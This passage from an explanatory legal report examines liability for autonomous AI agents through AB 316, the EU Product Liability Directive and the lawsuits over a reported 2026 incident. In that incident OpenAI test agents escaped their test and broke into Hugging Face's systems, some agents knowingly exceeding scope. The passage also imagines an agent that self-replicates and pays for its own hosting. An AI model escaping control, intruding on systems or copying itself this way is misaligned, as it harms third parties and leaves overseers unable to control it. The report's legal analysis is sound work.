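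AB 316 removes the defence that the agent acted by itself, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. The customer would still have to prove every part of her claim, and the defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame each other. A defendant may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and this may be hard to distinguish from the barred defence because much the same evidence could be used for both.

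### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a vendor's servers, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

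Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The developer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

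The rules on evidence could help someone like the retention customer a great deal:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. It limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
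4. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence the defendant has, so it would not help her if the vendor had already deleted its logs.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data that people do not use exclusively for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. The Directive would not cover money that the customer paid towards a false debt. Companies can't claim, which would exclude Hugging Face. A developer may escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.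 In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside these rules.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face itself has not brought the main cases over the attack. They come from nonprofits and state governments:

| Date in 2026 | Who is suing | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
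| 28 September | Florida, in a suit it began in June | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, nuisance and other claims | A temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Unfair competition, based on California's computer-crime law | An order against unauthorised access, including through agents |
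| November | Four nonprofits, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court orders |
| 16 November | California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, surrender of profits |

No court has yet upheld the allegations in these suits. Florida's original suit also predates the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes that suit, which concerns ChatGPT and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. The state later used the same suit to ask for the ban.

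LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone else to, and relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" is likely to be a problem for LASST. AB 316 stops OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it does not prove what OpenAI knew. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A court would have to decide whether to attribute that knowledge to the company, much as Gervais and Nay propose, or look for an employee who knew. Staff had seen agents misusing the package store in June, which is good evidence that they knew the agents were breaking the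 test's limits, but weaker evidence that they knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

LASST also has to show that it was harmed. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, calls Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and says LASST acted because Hugging Face had not. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims it was injured because it diverted dozens of hours of staff time to briefings about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue for unfair competition if it had to divert resources in response to the practice it is challenging. But OpenAI could argue that giving briefings about AI is LASST's job. It could also argue that AB 316 concerns harm an AI system did to the plaintiff, and that these agents harmed someone else.

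California avoids this difficulty because its attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Lawyers more often bring nuisance claims over hazards such as pollution, so OpenAI may dispute whether nuisance covers a failed experiment that mainly affected one company.

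Some of California's claims have support outside the lawsuit. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, and the outside investigators documented how hundreds of them took part. The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number does not show how serious the incidents were. California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas mainly with public or redacted material.

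In one passage, California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says an alert in its own systems also helped its staff make the connection. This difference has little bearing on whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but it could matter more to the claim that OpenAI's monitoring failed. In the same account, though, OpenAI also describes warning signs going back to May.

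OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. A spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Later improvements do not show that the earlier precautions were adequate, but they could affect what a judge still needs to order. Similar incidents at other companies do not help OpenAI much either, because they suggest that the risk was known, unless OpenAI can show that the others learned of it only afterwards.

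### Federal inquiries and the difficulty of criminal charges

Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation in September and held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. According to Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed a broader inquiry into several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the FBI had not announced any investigation of the intrusions by late September.

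The most obviously relevant criminal statute is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Several of its offences require that the accused acted knowingly or intentionally. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He expects it to be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intent to its company.

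Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could act against a company that tests its agents recklessly and lets them do substantial damage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to recklessly damage a computer, but only for someone who intentionally accessed it without authorisation. Prosecutors would therefore need to show more than a badly run test. An email showing that a manager knew agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and told staff to let them continue would be much stronger evidence, but no published account describes one.

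FBI Director Kash Patel told Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. That would exclude companies whose tests merely went wrong. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising to investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks criminal law.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies, with some hesitation, to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. In American tort law, people who keep dangerous wild animals are generally liable for the injuries the animals cause, even if the cage was locked. Ohm has asked Congress to consider a similar rule of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The rule might not cover the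 Hugging Face attack, but it could cover a similar attack on a hospital or power station.

On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. If Congress passed it, someone in Hugging Face's position would have a more direct claim than LASST has now.

### Agents with no known owner, or an owner who can't pay

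All of these rules depend on finding someone to sue. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that has copied itself to a rented server and pays for it from a digital wallet that only it controls. Lopez knows of no documented case of this but argues that no technical barrier prevents it.

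The person who launched Lucy could still be liable after losing control of it. Letting an agent copy itself and spend money could be negligent, and under AB 316 the agent's independence would not be a defence. However, it would be difficult to prove who launched it. One proposed remedy is the Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project launched in November 2026 to let people verify who is behind an agent, much as they can check who runs a website. Like other identifier schemes, it would miss operators who choose not to register.

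An operator may also be easy to find but have too little money to cover the harm. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states, an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The owners of such a company normally risk only what they put into it. In the earlier negligence example, approval cost $8,000 and prevented an expected loss of $15,000. Suppose the retention agent belonged to a company with only $50,000. The company can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from the 5 per cent risk is $2,500, and it saves money by leaving the agent unsupervised. Ordinary liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and its victims would recover at most a sixth of a $300,000 loss.

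Making the developer liable as well would give victims someone who could pay, and the developer could pass on some of the cost or refuse to serve careless operators. This works less well for a downloadable model, because its developer can't see who is using it or switch it off. Liability could also discourage people from publishing such models.

Compulsory insurance could work for operators, as it does for drivers. An insurer would probably charge more for an agent that can send email without approval, which would give even a poor company a reason to supervise it. For unidentified agents, governments could set up funds like those that pay victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. The new European Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.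 A fund would not stop the agent, so investigators would still need hosting companies to find and shut down its copies.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have the legal status of "electronic persons". Such a robot could owe damages itself, but this would help victims only if it had money, and a company might use the arrangement to avoid liability. Gervais and Nay argue that attributing an agent's acts to people achieves the practical aims of personhood without treating the agent as a person. That is right when investigators can identify those people, but it leaves Lucy's victims dependent on insurance or a fund.

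According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Even a company that accepted full responsibility for such a disaster might be unable to compensate most of the people it had harmed.
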